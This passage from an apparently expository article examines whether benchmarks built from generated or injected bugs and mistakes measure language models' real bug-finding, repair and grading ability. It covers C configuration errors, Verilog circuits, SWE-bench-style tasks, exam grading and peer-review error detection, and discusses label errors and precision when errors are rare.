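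A parser finds errors of grammar, such as a missing bracket, but does not check whether names have been declared. `int x = abc;` is grammatical C even if `abc` is never declared, and `struct info userinfo;` is grammatical even if the type is never defined. A type checker checks declarations, and TypeChef's documentation lists it as a separate component that runs after the parser.

Gheyi and colleagues ran TypeChef on all 5,000 snippets and counted an error only when the first two stages failed. TypeChef reported 638 of the 2,665 faulty snippets and none of the 2,335 that compile. Measured against Clang, TypeChef had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.24 and an accuracy of 59%.

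The low recall mainly reflects how the researchers used TypeChef. Most of the faulty snippets have errors in names or declarations, which are largely found by type checking, and the researchers did not count type errors. They acknowledge this and do not present the result as a ranking of TypeChef against language models. Counting type errors would presumably have raised the recall, but that result would have needed checking too. Kästner, who leads the TypeChef project, writes that its type checker should report the same errors as a compiler run on each configuration, and regrets that the developers never tested it that way.

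### Scoring the model with the wrong reference tool

The comparison with TypeChef also shows what happens when a reference tool checks something narrower than the benchmark is supposed to measure. The researchers did not calculate the score they would have obtained by using TypeChef's verdicts as the correct answers, without Clang, but it can be calculated from their counts.

| | TypeChef right | TypeChef wrong |
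|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B right | 2,744 | 1,962 |
| GPT-OSS-20B wrong | 229 | 65 |

A verdict counts as right here if it agrees with Clang's. Each verdict is either "error" or "no error", so GPT-OSS-20B and TypeChef agreed with each other on the 2,744 snippets where both were right and the 65 where both were wrong, or 2,809 in total. With TypeChef as the answer key instead of Clang, the same answers from GPT-OSS-20B would have scored 56.2% rather than 94.1%.

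The score would also make the model appear to raise false alarms constantly. The model reported errors in 2,823 snippets, including 635 of TypeChef's 638, so its recall would be 99.5% but its precision only 22%. Most of the reports counted as false alarms were real errors that a parser cannot detect.

The mismatched answer key would also distort rankings. A program that always answered "no error" would score 87% against TypeChef and 47% against Clang. With the mismatched key, this useless program would score about 31 points above GPT-OSS-20B. These label errors all go in the same direction, so they can reverse the order of a good model and a bad one, whereas random errors shrink the gap between them.

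TypeChef's precision of 1.00 would not have revealed this, because every error it reported was real. The 2,027 wrong labels were all among the snippets it passed. Anyone using a reference tool therefore needs to examine cases where it finds nothing, and to test it on known errors of each kind the benchmark is meant to cover. Even a few snippets with undeclared variables would probably have exposed the problem.

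### One hundred files from real projects

In their second study, Gheyi and colleagues tested models on files closer to a programmer's actual work, drawn from five established C projects: BusyBox, the plotting program Gnuplot, the Apache web server, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim. From each project, they took one file as it was just before programmers fixed a known configuration-dependent error, which gave them five files with natural faults. They then chose 19 other files from each project and inserted one fault into each by hand, for a total of 95 injected faults.

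The files range from 42 to 7,238 lines, compared with 4 to 25 for the snippets. They also include the nested and undisciplined conditions that the snippets lack, with nesting up to six levels deep.

In June 2026, the researchers opened each file in a code editor and asked Codex-GPT5.5, an OpenAI coding assistant, to find compilation errors. The assistant could consult the rest of the project but had no information about where the fault was. One researcher judged whether any reported problem matched the known fault, and a second reviewed every decision.

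Codex-GPT5.5 found 90 of the 95 injected faults and four of the five natural ones, or 94 of 100 overall. Five natural faults are too few for a useful estimate, since the 95% confidence interval around the observed 80% runs from about 28% to 99%.

The misses were concentrated in files with many macros.

| Different macros in the file's conditions | Files | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 29 | 28 |
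| 3–5 | 23 | 23 |
| 6–13 | 24 | 24 |
| 14–50 | 24 | 19 |

If the six misses had been distributed at random, at least five would have fallen in the last group only about 0.3% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers examined several characteristics of the files and the number of macros showed the most striking pattern. Files with many macros also tend to be longer and more deeply nested, and three of the six misses were in Gnuplot, so the macros themselves may not be the cause. Still, the result matters for the generated benchmark because none of its snippets has more than five macros, and in project files with five or fewer, Codex-GPT5.5 missed only one of the 52 faults.

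The natural fault that Codex-GPT5.5 missed was very simple. In the longest Gnuplot file in the study, a programmer had typed `disp` instead of the variable's name, `dpy`, in code that the compiler includes only when a certain feature is off. GPT-OSS-20B detected this kind of error, an undeclared name, in 99.7% of the snippets. But here the error was near the end of a file with 7,238 lines and 50 macros. Codex-GPT5.5 reported three other possible problems in the file.

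In another case, the researchers removed an opening brace from a 4,072-line Vim file, and the assistant reported no problems. When they later named the function and asked whether it was missing a brace, the assistant explained the fault correctly. So it could understand the error but had failed to find it. A 16-line snippet removes most of the search, because the model has so little code to look through.

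### How the project files were checked

The answers in the second study are less certain than the labels on the snippets. For an injected fault, the recorded answer is the change the researchers made. They read each altered file to confirm the change was as intended, but they did not build the projects in every relevant configuration to confirm that compilation fails, so some faults could be in code that no permitted configuration includes.

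Every file contained a known fault, so the study could not measure how often the assistant raises false alarms on correct files. The assistant reported 141 problems, of which 94 matched the known faults. Nobody checked the other 47, and some may be real errors. If all 47 were false alarms, the assistant's precision would be 67%. Precision could be much lower on ordinary project files, most of which presumably compile.

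The researchers also tried to analyse a BusyBox file with TypeChef. The tool requires the location of a project's shared files and the macros the compiler defines, and they could not reconstruct enough of this information. TypeChef printed a message that parsing had succeeded, but according to its log, the first stage had failed in every configuration. Anyone relying on the message would have recorded the file as free of errors. The researchers left the attempt out of their results, so the second study has no independent reference tool.

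### Two scores of 94%

GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.1% on the generated snippets and Codex-GPT5.5 scored 94% on the project files. The two studies differ in almost every respect that affects a score, so these similar results don't establish that generated snippets barely overstate performance.

| | Generated snippets | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-OSS-20B | Codex-GPT5.5 |
| Source of the correct answer | Clang, run on every configuration | Record of the known or injected fault |
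| Cases without a fault | 2,335 | None |
| What counts as finding a fault | Reporting any error in a faulty snippet | Describing the particular fault |
| What the score measures | Accuracy | Recall |

Codex-GPT5.5 is a different model that could consult a whole project, and it may be considerably more capable. If so, it could get the same score on the project files even if they were much harder than the snippets.

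Comparing recall with recall would remove one difference. GPT-OSS-20B's recall on the snippets was 97.4%, about three points above Codex-GPT5.5's recall on the project files. But the rules for counting a fault as found also differ. In five of the six project files where Codex-GPT5.5 missed the known fault, it reported some other problem. Under the rule for the snippets, where any reported error counts, it would have been credited with 99 of 100. Its recall would then be between one and two points higher than GPT-OSS-20B's on the snippets.

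To measure how far the snippets overstate performance, researchers would need to test the same model on both the snippets and the project files and score it by the same rule. For example, they could run Codex-GPT5.5 on a few hundred snippets and require it to describe the fault in each. That would still mostly compare generated faults with injected ones, since only five of the 100 faults in the project files arose naturally.

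## Injected bugs compared with bugs that arose in ordinary work

Software testing researchers have long asked whether injected faults are as hard to find as natural ones. Natural faults are scarce and take work to isolate, so since the late 1970s researchers have injected faults into correct programs, much as Gheyi and colleagues did with 95 of their C project files.

The usual way to inject bugs is mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement. Each altered copy is called a mutant, and the rule that produces it is a mutation operator. A test suite catches a mutant if at least one test fails on it. If mutants behave like real faults, the share of mutants a suite catches indicates what share of real faults it would catch.

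In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared injected bugs, called mutants, with 38 known real faults in a European Space Agency program. Across 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each, the median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

Andrews and colleagues also examined seven smaller programs into which engineers had put faults by hand, trying to make them realistic. The test suites' detection rate was about 22 percentage points lower for these faults than for the mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that the hand-made faults were unusually hard to detect. The researchers who assembled them had discarded about 38% of the candidates because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because too few did.

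One program with 38 real faults is a narrow basis for a general rule. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, the researchers compared two test suites that differed only in one test, which exposed the fault, and checked whether that test also caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. The researchers had started from 1,179 recorded fixes and kept only faults that they could isolate and reproduce with a test.

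Mutants may work less well for other purposes. Patterson and colleagues studied methods for choosing which tests to run first and concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults, as cited in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018). *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cautions that standard mutation operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms and data structures.

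All of this research concerns tests, which run a program and check its results without using its code. A wrong symbol and a badly designed algorithm can be equally hard for a test to catch if they produce wrong results equally rarely. But a language model reviewing code has to find the error by reading, and a single wrong symbol may be much easier to spot than a badly designed algorithm. The agreement between 75% and 76% therefore doesn't show that mutants make a fair benchmark for models.

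### Mutants written by language models

Language models can also write the mutants. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated more than 700,000 mutants with several methods and compared them with 851 real Java bugs. They checked whether the tests that expose each real bug also caught the mutants. On average, the tests did so for 76% of the bugs when models wrote the mutants and 44% when rule-based tools did. The researchers' own prompt reached 91% with DeepSeek-V3, while Major, the better of the two rule-based tools, reached 67%.

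The model-written mutants were also more varied. The most varied sets introduced 49 kinds of syntax element not found in the original code, while Major's introduced two. But about 24% of GPT-4o's mutants failed to compile, compared with 2% of Major's. Both language models date from 2024, so the failure rate may well be lower with current models.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes another common measure of realism, the Ochiai coefficient. It is the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug, divided by the square root of the number that fail on the mutant times the number that fail on the real bug. If a real bug makes four tests fail, a mutant makes nine fail, and three tests are in both groups, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. This measure also doesn't account for how easy the bug is to see, so a mutant that makes exactly the same tests fail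 as the real bug scores 1 even if a comment beside it labels it as an error.

When injecting bugs, language models can change code more freely than rule-based tools. In a comparison on the cloud software OpenStack, *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) found that a model could rewrite exception handling or several related statements at once, which a rule-based tool can do only if somebody has written an operator for it. However, the model sometimes replaced too much of the original code, and the paper cautions that its changes do not necessarily represent real faults.

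### Natural and injected bugs in the same 42 circuits

The most direct comparison of how well models find the two kinds of bug comes from hardware design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tests models on code in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of its 114 designs has a specification, a correct module and a faulty one. In 97 designs, the faulty module is a Qwen2.5-Coder model's failed attempt to write the circuit. These faults are natural because the model was trying to write correct code. Engineers injected the faults in the other 17 by hand.

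Every correct module passes its tests in a simulator called Icarus Verilog, and every faulty one fails them. The evaluated model receives the specification and one module, isn't told that another version exists, and judges whether the module is correct without running the code. Mahmud evaluated 12 models in November 2026, counting Claude Haiku 5.5 twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

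For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had a version with an injected bug. A rule made one change to the correct module, such as swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression or turning "equal" into "not equal". The natural bugs in these 42 designs all came from code-writing models. Twelve models judged every design, which gave 504 verdicts on each kind of module.

| | With the natural bugs | With the injected bugs |
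|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The models caught 98.2% of the injected bugs and 94.4% of the natural ones, so a benchmark built from the injected bugs would overstate their recall by 3.8 points. It would also understate the share of bugs they miss by a factor of about three (1.8% instead of 5.6%), which matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on these models.

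The correct modules are the same in both columns of the table, so the false-alarm rates in the second row should differ only because the models' answers vary from one run to the next. They differ by seven verdicts, which gives a rough idea of the size of that variation. The gap in missed bugs, in the first row, is larger, at 19 verdicts.

Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in the study, missed nine of the natural bugs and four of the injected ones. Without it, the totals are 19 natural bugs and 5 injected ones missed, each out of 462, so the gap doesn't depend on that model. Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than injected ones, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one injected bug and no natural ones.

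The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Mahmud's significance test on the pooled verdicts gives p < 0.001, but it treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent. The pairs come from only 42 designs, and models tend to make mistakes on the same ones. The 19 misses by models other than Llama could come from as few as three designs. No single model's difference in accuracy was statistically significant after Mahmud corrected for multiple comparisons.

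Mahmud's explanation is that a rule changes a single visible symbol, whereas a model's bug is part of code written to look right. Memory may also contribute. Mahmud notes that the correct modules come from a public benchmark and may be in the models' training data. If so, an injected bug changes one symbol in code the models have seen, while a natural bug is in code they have never seen.

The overstatement also depends heavily on the rule used to inject the bugs. On the full set of 50 designs with injected bugs, the models missed 5.0% of the swapped conditional outcomes, almost the same as the 5.6% of natural bugs they missed on the 42 shared designs. Someone who had used only that rule would have found hardly any overstatement. By contrast, none of the 12 models missed any of the 11 bugs made by swapping logical operators such as "and" and "or".

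A model can also miss few bugs by rejecting nearly everything. On the 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. The miss rate of such a model can't differ much between easy and hard bugs. The model also gets credit for bugs it didn't identify. In one faulty module, the reset signal took effect at the wrong time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both overlooked this but objected to a legal line elsewhere, so the benchmark counted the bug as found.

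Mahmud therefore had other models check the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections, and a person reviewed those the models considered false. Only 1,234 explanations identified the actual defect. Counting the rest as misses would raise the share of bugs missed on the 114 designs from 4.3% to 9.8%. There was no such check for the injected bugs, so the gap between the two kinds of bug could be wider or narrower than the table suggests.

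The comparison covers bugs injected by simple rules and bugs that Qwen models made while writing modules of at most 134 lines. It doesn't show how hard human engineers' bugs are, or how hard bugs injected by a language model would be.

### Six wrong labels and half of the missed bugs

Mahmud originally had 120 designs, on which the models appeared to miss 118 bugs. Half of these misses (59) came from six designs. In all six, the module labelled as faulty was functionally equivalent to the correct one and failed its tests only because of how the simulator works.

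Three of the modules contained an explicit delay, an instruction that makes a simulated signal wait before it changes. Their logic was identical to the correct module's, but the signal arrived too late for the test. In two other designs, the correct module set a starting value that the specification did not require and that has no equivalent in a manufactured circuit. The supposedly faulty module didn't set one, so the two differed on one check out of 100 or more. In the sixth, the simulator skipped an update at time zero. All 12 models judged that module correct, and the benchmark marked them all wrong.

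The models missed 8.2% of the bugs with the six designs included and 4.3% without them. The bad labels also made most of the evaluated models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from a specially trained version of the code-writing model. That version produced ten of the faulty modules, three of which were modules with delays. On the other seven, nine of the 12 models missed no bugs.

These label errors would also have exaggerated the difference between natural and injected bugs. Two of the six designs also had an injected version, and if Mahmud had left them in the comparison, the count of missed natural bugs could have risen from 28 of 504 (5.6%) to as many as 52 of 528 (9.8%). A researcher who finds that models do worse on natural bugs should therefore check those bugs' labels with particular care.

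Mahmud did the audit after the models had answered, so looking for bad labels only where models did badly would have inflated their scores. Mahmud instead looked for signs in the code and the simulator's output: delays, starting values and modules that failed very few checks. At least one other flaw remains in the 114 designs. One circuit's specification contradicts its correct module, and all 12 models followed the specification and rejected the module. Those rejections make up 12 of the models' 325 false alarms.

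### Bugs that give themselves away

A language model asked to inject bugs can produce much easier ones than any mutation rule does. For DebugBench, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 put bugs into 4,253 solutions to programming exercises in C++, Java and Python, then checked the results by hand. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) found in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* that 832 of DebugBench's 1,414 Python programs (59%) do not parse, so Python rejects them before running any code.

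DebugBench deliberately includes missing colons and unclosed quotation marks among its bug types. Any Python installation reports these errors immediately, so nobody needs a language model to find them. Other bugs in DebugBench are labelled in the code. One program has a variable called `unclosedString`, and another has the comment "Here is the bug". A model can find these bugs without understanding the program.

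Szalontai and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in their own benchmark, MegaBugFix. They searched a public archive of almost 14 million answers to programming problems for cases where the same person had submitted a wrong answer and a similar correct one. They used 10,310 such pairs to train an open model, WizardCoder-13B, to turn correct programs into wrong ones. The model writes a diff, a listing that marks the lines to remove and add, with unchanged lines around them. Earlier versions that had to write out the whole program often returned it unchanged.

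The trained model then made ten attempts to break each of 3,438 correct programs. Szalontai and colleagues removed every result that did not parse, still passed its tests, duplicated another or changed too much of the program. This left 12,629 faulty programs, about 37% of the attempts.

When asked to repair the programs, 13 open models consistently scored lower than they did on three existing benchmarks: QuixBugs, HumanEvalFix and the Python part of MdEval. The gap was especially large for two of the smaller models, CodeGemma-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. This is good evidence that model-written bugs do not have to be easy.

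Comparing MegaBugFix with three other benchmarks does not show that its injected bugs are as hard as real ones, because the other three do not represent ordinary work well. QuixBugs has 40 short programs, each with an error on one line. The average bug in HumanEvalFix involves 1.1 changed lines, compared with 4.3 in MegaBugFix. In a hypothetical example, models repair 80% of the bugs in an older benchmark and 60% of those in a new one. The new benchmark overstates their performance by 20 points if they would repair 40% of real bugs, but understates it by 15 if they would repair 75%. The score on the older benchmark is 80% in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which is true.

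Szalontai and colleagues mention two collections of bugs from real projects, Defects4J and BugsInPy, but did not test the 13 models on them. They also argue that MegaBugFix's bugs are realistic because four small models became better at fixing bugs after training on them. However, they again measured the improvement on HumanEvalFix and MdEval, so the result shows that the training helps on those benchmarks. Training on thousands of unrealistic bugs might help on them too.

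### Generated and real bugs in the same files

Unlike MegaBugFix, *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with bugs from real projects. The researchers collected 13,407 fixes that programmers had made in 688 Python projects and reversed them, so that each one turned the corrected code back into the buggy code. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on these reversed fixes. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model carries it out. The descriptions look like ordinary editing instructions, and the other model is not told that they introduce a bug.

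Chen and colleagues then generated bugs in the same files that appear in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems that users reported in Python projects. Four models, working as agents that can explore and edit a whole project, tried to fix both the real and the generated bugs. The table also includes bugs that Qwen3.5-9B wrote when prompted to, without the special training.

| Agent's model | Real bugs solved | Bugs from prompting alone | SWE-at-Scale | SWE-at-Scale+ |
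|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% | 78% | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70% | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94% | 52% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 97% | 65% | 44% | 37% |

All the generated bugs were harder than the real ones. A benchmark made with SWE-at-Scale would understate these agents' performance on SWE-bench Verified by 38 to 53 points, whereas the injected bugs in Mahmud's circuits overstated performance.

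The real tasks may be unusually easy, though. SWE-bench Verified consists of old problems from popular projects whose fixes are public, so the agents' models may have seen the answers in training. Chen and colleagues also report that the same four agents solved only 24% to 63% of the tasks in DeepSWE, which are new, written by experts, and have unpublished solutions. DeepSWE isn't a sample of ordinary bugs either, since its creators wanted long and demanding tasks, but these scores still suggest that some of the gap comes from the age of the real tasks.

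People wrote the problem reports for the real bugs, but a language model wrote those for the generated bugs, working from the code change and a failing test. If a report omits something the test requires, even a capable agent can fail. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking that a skilled programmer could solve each task from its report. The generated bugs were also larger, averaging about 19 changed lines, compared with 14 for the real ones.

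SWE-at-Scale+ ranked the four agents in the same order as the real tasks did, but SWE-at-Scale moved DeepSeek-V4-Flash from third place to first. The bugs from prompting alone also put it first, 13 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Flash, which had beaten it by five points on the real bugs. The top three scores on the real tasks are close together and near 100%, so the true order of those three agents is not very certain.

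### How filtering makes bugs harder

The difficulty of a set of generated bugs depends largely on which bugs its creators keep. In *SWE-at-Scale*, a bug had to break at least one test that had previously passed, and people discarded trivial changes. The hand-made faults that Andrews and colleagues studied became harder than real ones when their creators removed the easiest 38%. Kim and colleagues' system, AutoSciBench, goes further by rewriting a task until models fail it.

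In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) deleted the body of a function or class from a real Python project and asked a model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to write a replacement from the surrounding code and documentation. They never asked for a bug. If the new version failed any of the project's tests, they kept it as a faulty program. Of 21,804 attempts, 9,459 were usable.

These errors are closer to natural faults than to injected ones, and they resemble the failed circuits in Mahmud's benchmark. When Pham and colleagues asked the same Qwen model to repair them, it fixed 13% of the functions and 6% of the classes. It solved 17% of SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real bugs.

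But all the generated bugs are in code that this model had already tried to write and got wrong, so the filter selects tasks that are hard for this model. A stronger model, or one with different weaknesses, might repair them much more easily. The low repair rate therefore isn't evidence that the bugs are as hard as real ones for models in general.

### Can people tell the difference?

Pham and colleagues also tested whether people could tell their generated bugs from real ones on GitHub. Eleven people with Python experience looked at a mixture of both. For each bug, they saw the faulty code, the fix, the error messages and a short description written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged whether it was real or generated. They were right in 55% of 377 judgements, where guessing would give about 50%.

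The participants recognised 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the generated ones. Much of that difference comes from their tendency to answer "real", which they did 60% of the time. They called 125 of the 193 real bugs real (65%) and 101 of the 184 generated ones (55%). With this many judgements, a ten-point gap is about the smallest that would be statistically significant, so the participants may have been slightly able to tell the two apart. Having a model describe every bug in the same style probably made their task harder, because it removed the programmers' own words.

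Chen and colleagues had three software engineers compare a generated bug with a real one in the same code and choose the one they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the generated bug in 56% of cases for SWE-at-Scale and 61% for SWE-at-Scale+. If they could not tell the two kinds apart, they would choose the generated bug about 50% of the time. The higher rates suggest that the engineers were choosing bugs that looked typical, and real bugs are often odd.

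Injected bugs that look realistic don't necessarily match real bugs in difficulty. The engineers found the bugs from SWE-at-Scale+ most convincing, but solve rates on them were the furthest from those on the real tasks. The bugs from prompting alone were much less convincing to the engineers, but were closer to the real ones in difficulty than the bugs from either version of SWE-at-Scale.

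## Generated mistakes compared with people's mistakes

Answers in most of the comparisons so far were checked by compilers, simulators and test suites. No program can decide how many marks a student's proof deserves or whether a reviewer has misread a paper, so people have to supply the correct answers, and they may disagree. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert graders gave the same mark to only 32.3% of 65 undergraduate answers. A model that matched one of these graders a third of the time would be doing as well as the other grader.

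### Grading 224 exam answers

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models grade students' mathematics with how well they grade generated mathematics. The researchers collected handwritten answers from high-school exams in autumn 2025, on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Software converted the handwriting to text, and a model corrected the text against the scanned page. The researchers then removed answers whose remaining transcription errors might affect the mark, and kept 16 answers to each of 14 problems, 224 in all.

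Seven fairly small language models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems. The prompt for each model was to act as a high-school student and solve the problem. The models were not told to make mistakes, so their errors were genuine failures, like most of the faulty circuits in Mahmud's benchmark. Experts marked both sets the same way, and the two sets had similar proportions of weak, middling and strong answers.

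Four models then graded everything, using a reference solution that showed how many marks each step was worth.

| Grader | Exact mark, generated answers | Exact mark, real answers | Off by 2+ marks, generated | Off by 2+ marks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
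| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Every model did worse on the real answers. A benchmark made from the generated answers would overstate the graders' accuracy by 12 to 30 points. It would also put Gemini 3 Pro ten points ahead of Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two were level on real answers. Only DeepSeek-V3.2's gap in large errors is small enough to be due to chance.

Disagreement between human markers explains little of this. A second person re-marked 50 of the real answers, gave the same mark to 82% of them, and never differed from the first marker by two marks or more.

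The way the researchers chose the real answers may have widened the gap. The main text describes a uniform random sample, but an appendix describes one chosen to preserve a range of performance levels and types of error. If the researchers selected for variety, the 224 answers include more unusual ones than a typical set of exam answers would.

### Why the students' answers were harder to grade

Mao and colleagues first tried three other ways of prompting the grader, but exact agreement on real answers stayed between 35% and 39%, and the share of large errors rose with all three. Showing the grader two marked answers to the same problem didn't help much either. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro still gave the exact mark to fewer than 40% of real answers, compared with 58.5% of generated ones.

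The next experiment tested whether untidy presentation caused the grading errors. A model rewrote 72 badly graded answers in textbook style, with instructions to keep every error and omission. Gemini 3 Pro was still at least two marks off on 64 of them. The rewriting may not explain the other eight improvements either, because answers selected for bad grading will tend to be graded more accurately the second time, even if nobody rewrites them.

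The students' errors were also more varied. The researchers used a numerical measure of meaning and found that generated errors were on average 35% closer to the errors most similar to them than student errors were. Some of that closeness probably arose because the same model wrote two or three answers to each problem, often at nearly the same settings. When the researchers left out the Qwen models' answers, the difference fell to 15%.

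Finally, they measured how well a small language model could predict each step of an incorrect passage. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students' steps averaged 0.11 and the generated steps 0.33, and two other models gave similar results. This fits the idea that graders have trouble with unfamiliar reasoning. But the researchers do not show that the less predictable student answers were graded less accurately than the others, so the low predictability may be unrelated to the grading errors.

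The printed examples suggest a simpler cause. In all four, the model was too generous. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. Gemini 3 Pro noticed the mistake but gave credit for the later steps and awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Another student found the correct area of a triangle without showing the algebra, and received 14 marks from the model and 9 from the expert.

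The prompt may have encouraged this, since its instructions were to reward correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved". Students probably skip more steps than models do, so a lenient grader would misgrade students' work more often. Part of the gap may therefore come from different marking standards, with the models detecting the errors but not penalizing them.

Models have graded real students' work better when each decision was narrower. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026), models graded photographs of work from two university courses, deciding separately on each item in the instructor's marking scheme. Accuracy was high, and 87% of the best model's errors came from misreading the handwriting. Deciding on a single item leaves less room for leniency than giving a mark out of 14.

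### False statements in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated false statements in peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess a paper before publication. They counted a statement as false, or "hallucinated", if the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support it.

The researchers began with a taxonomy of errors. Its nine broad categories, such as wrong numbers, wrong names and exaggeration, came from earlier work. Three language models divided each category into narrower types, and the researchers kept a type only if at least two of the models had proposed something similar. People then merged overlapping types, leaving 205 narrow types, such as replacing the year of a citation.

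Lin and colleagues took 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. For each sentence in the reviews, the model Qwen3-32B picked types of error that would fit, then rewrote the sentence to contain one. A last check discarded rewrites that meant the same as the original. As they describe the procedure, neither the rewriting nor the last check used the paper under review, so a few of the "false" statements may be true.

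Without special training, most models did poorly on the generated reviews. GPT-5.2 classified 58% of them correctly (guessing would get about 50%). Qwen3-32B reached 90% after training on similar examples. When the researchers trained it only on ICLR reviews and tested it on NeurIPS reviews, it had 86% accuracy, 85% recall and 87% precision.

Such a detector might merely have learned to recognise machine-written sentences, because a model wrote every false statement and people wrote the rest. The researchers had Mistral and Llama models write new false statements, and the detector's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, changed by at most two points. That rules out heavy reliance on features peculiar to Qwen3-32B's writing, but not on features common to language models' writing. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal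 and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to remove such shortcuts by making the generator match the style of the correct text. The resulting detectors also worked across generators, but the researchers again tested them on generated errors.

Lin and colleagues then tested their detectors on real errors. Two experts read 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 reviews with false statements. None of the detectors had trained on these reviews.

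| Detector | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on generated errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |

The trained detector found all 20 errors, which is compatible with a true recall above about 83%, so the generated benchmark's 85% did not overstate recall. Training contributed little to this result, because Qwen3-32B found 19 errors without it and GPT-OSS-120B found all 20 by flagging a third of the reviews. Training did clearly reduce the number of false alarms.

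Even so, the trained detector had a false-alarm rate of 22% on real reviews, higher than the roughly 13% inferred from its scores on generated reviews. Some false alarms occurred because reviewers repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper they were reviewing. The benchmark may also have understated the rate because the researchers built it from reviews that agreed with the conference's own summary of the discussion, which left out the more eccentric ones.

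### Precision when errors are rare

The fall in precision from 87% to 7.4% looks like a failure of the detector, but most of it is arithmetic. If *p* is the prevalence (the share of reviews that contain an error), *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the detector had kept the 85% recall and 13% false-alarm rate it had on generated reviews, it would have found 17 of the 20 real reviews with errors and wrongly flagged about 148 of the 1,141 without. Only 17 of its 165 reports would have been correct, a precision of 10%. The table repeats the calculation for other prevalences.

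| Share of reviews with an error | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1.7% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

The formula implies that the odds of an error in a flagged review are the odds before checking multiplied by *r*/*f*. Among the real reviews, the odds before checking were 1 to 57. For the trained Qwen3-32B, *r*/*f* was 4.5, which raises the odds only to about 1 to 13. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was about 320, which raises them to nearly 6 to 1. At this prevalence, even a detector that catches every error needs a false-alarm rate below 1.8% for half its reports to be correct.

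A benchmark in which half the reviews contain errors hides this difference. With the same recall and false-alarm rates as on the real reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 would have a precision of 99.7% there and the trained Qwen3-32B 82%. Both look usable. On the real reviews, one was right in 17 of its 20 reports and the other in 20 of 272. (Seventeen of 20 is itself a small sample, with an interval from about 62% to 97%.)

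A second check by Lin and colleagues gave a similar result. They ran a trained detector on 13,803 real reviews, and experts who inspected 200 of the flagged reviews confirmed 11 (5.5%). Such a detector can still save work, since rereading 272 reviews is much quicker than rereading 1,161, but its reports need checking before anyone acts on them.

A much less sensitive tool can have high precision where mistakes are common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers that found only 60% of 90 injected mistakes. In 60 randomly chosen papers, it reported 316 possible mistakes, and researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83% and an average of more than four confirmed mistakes per paper.

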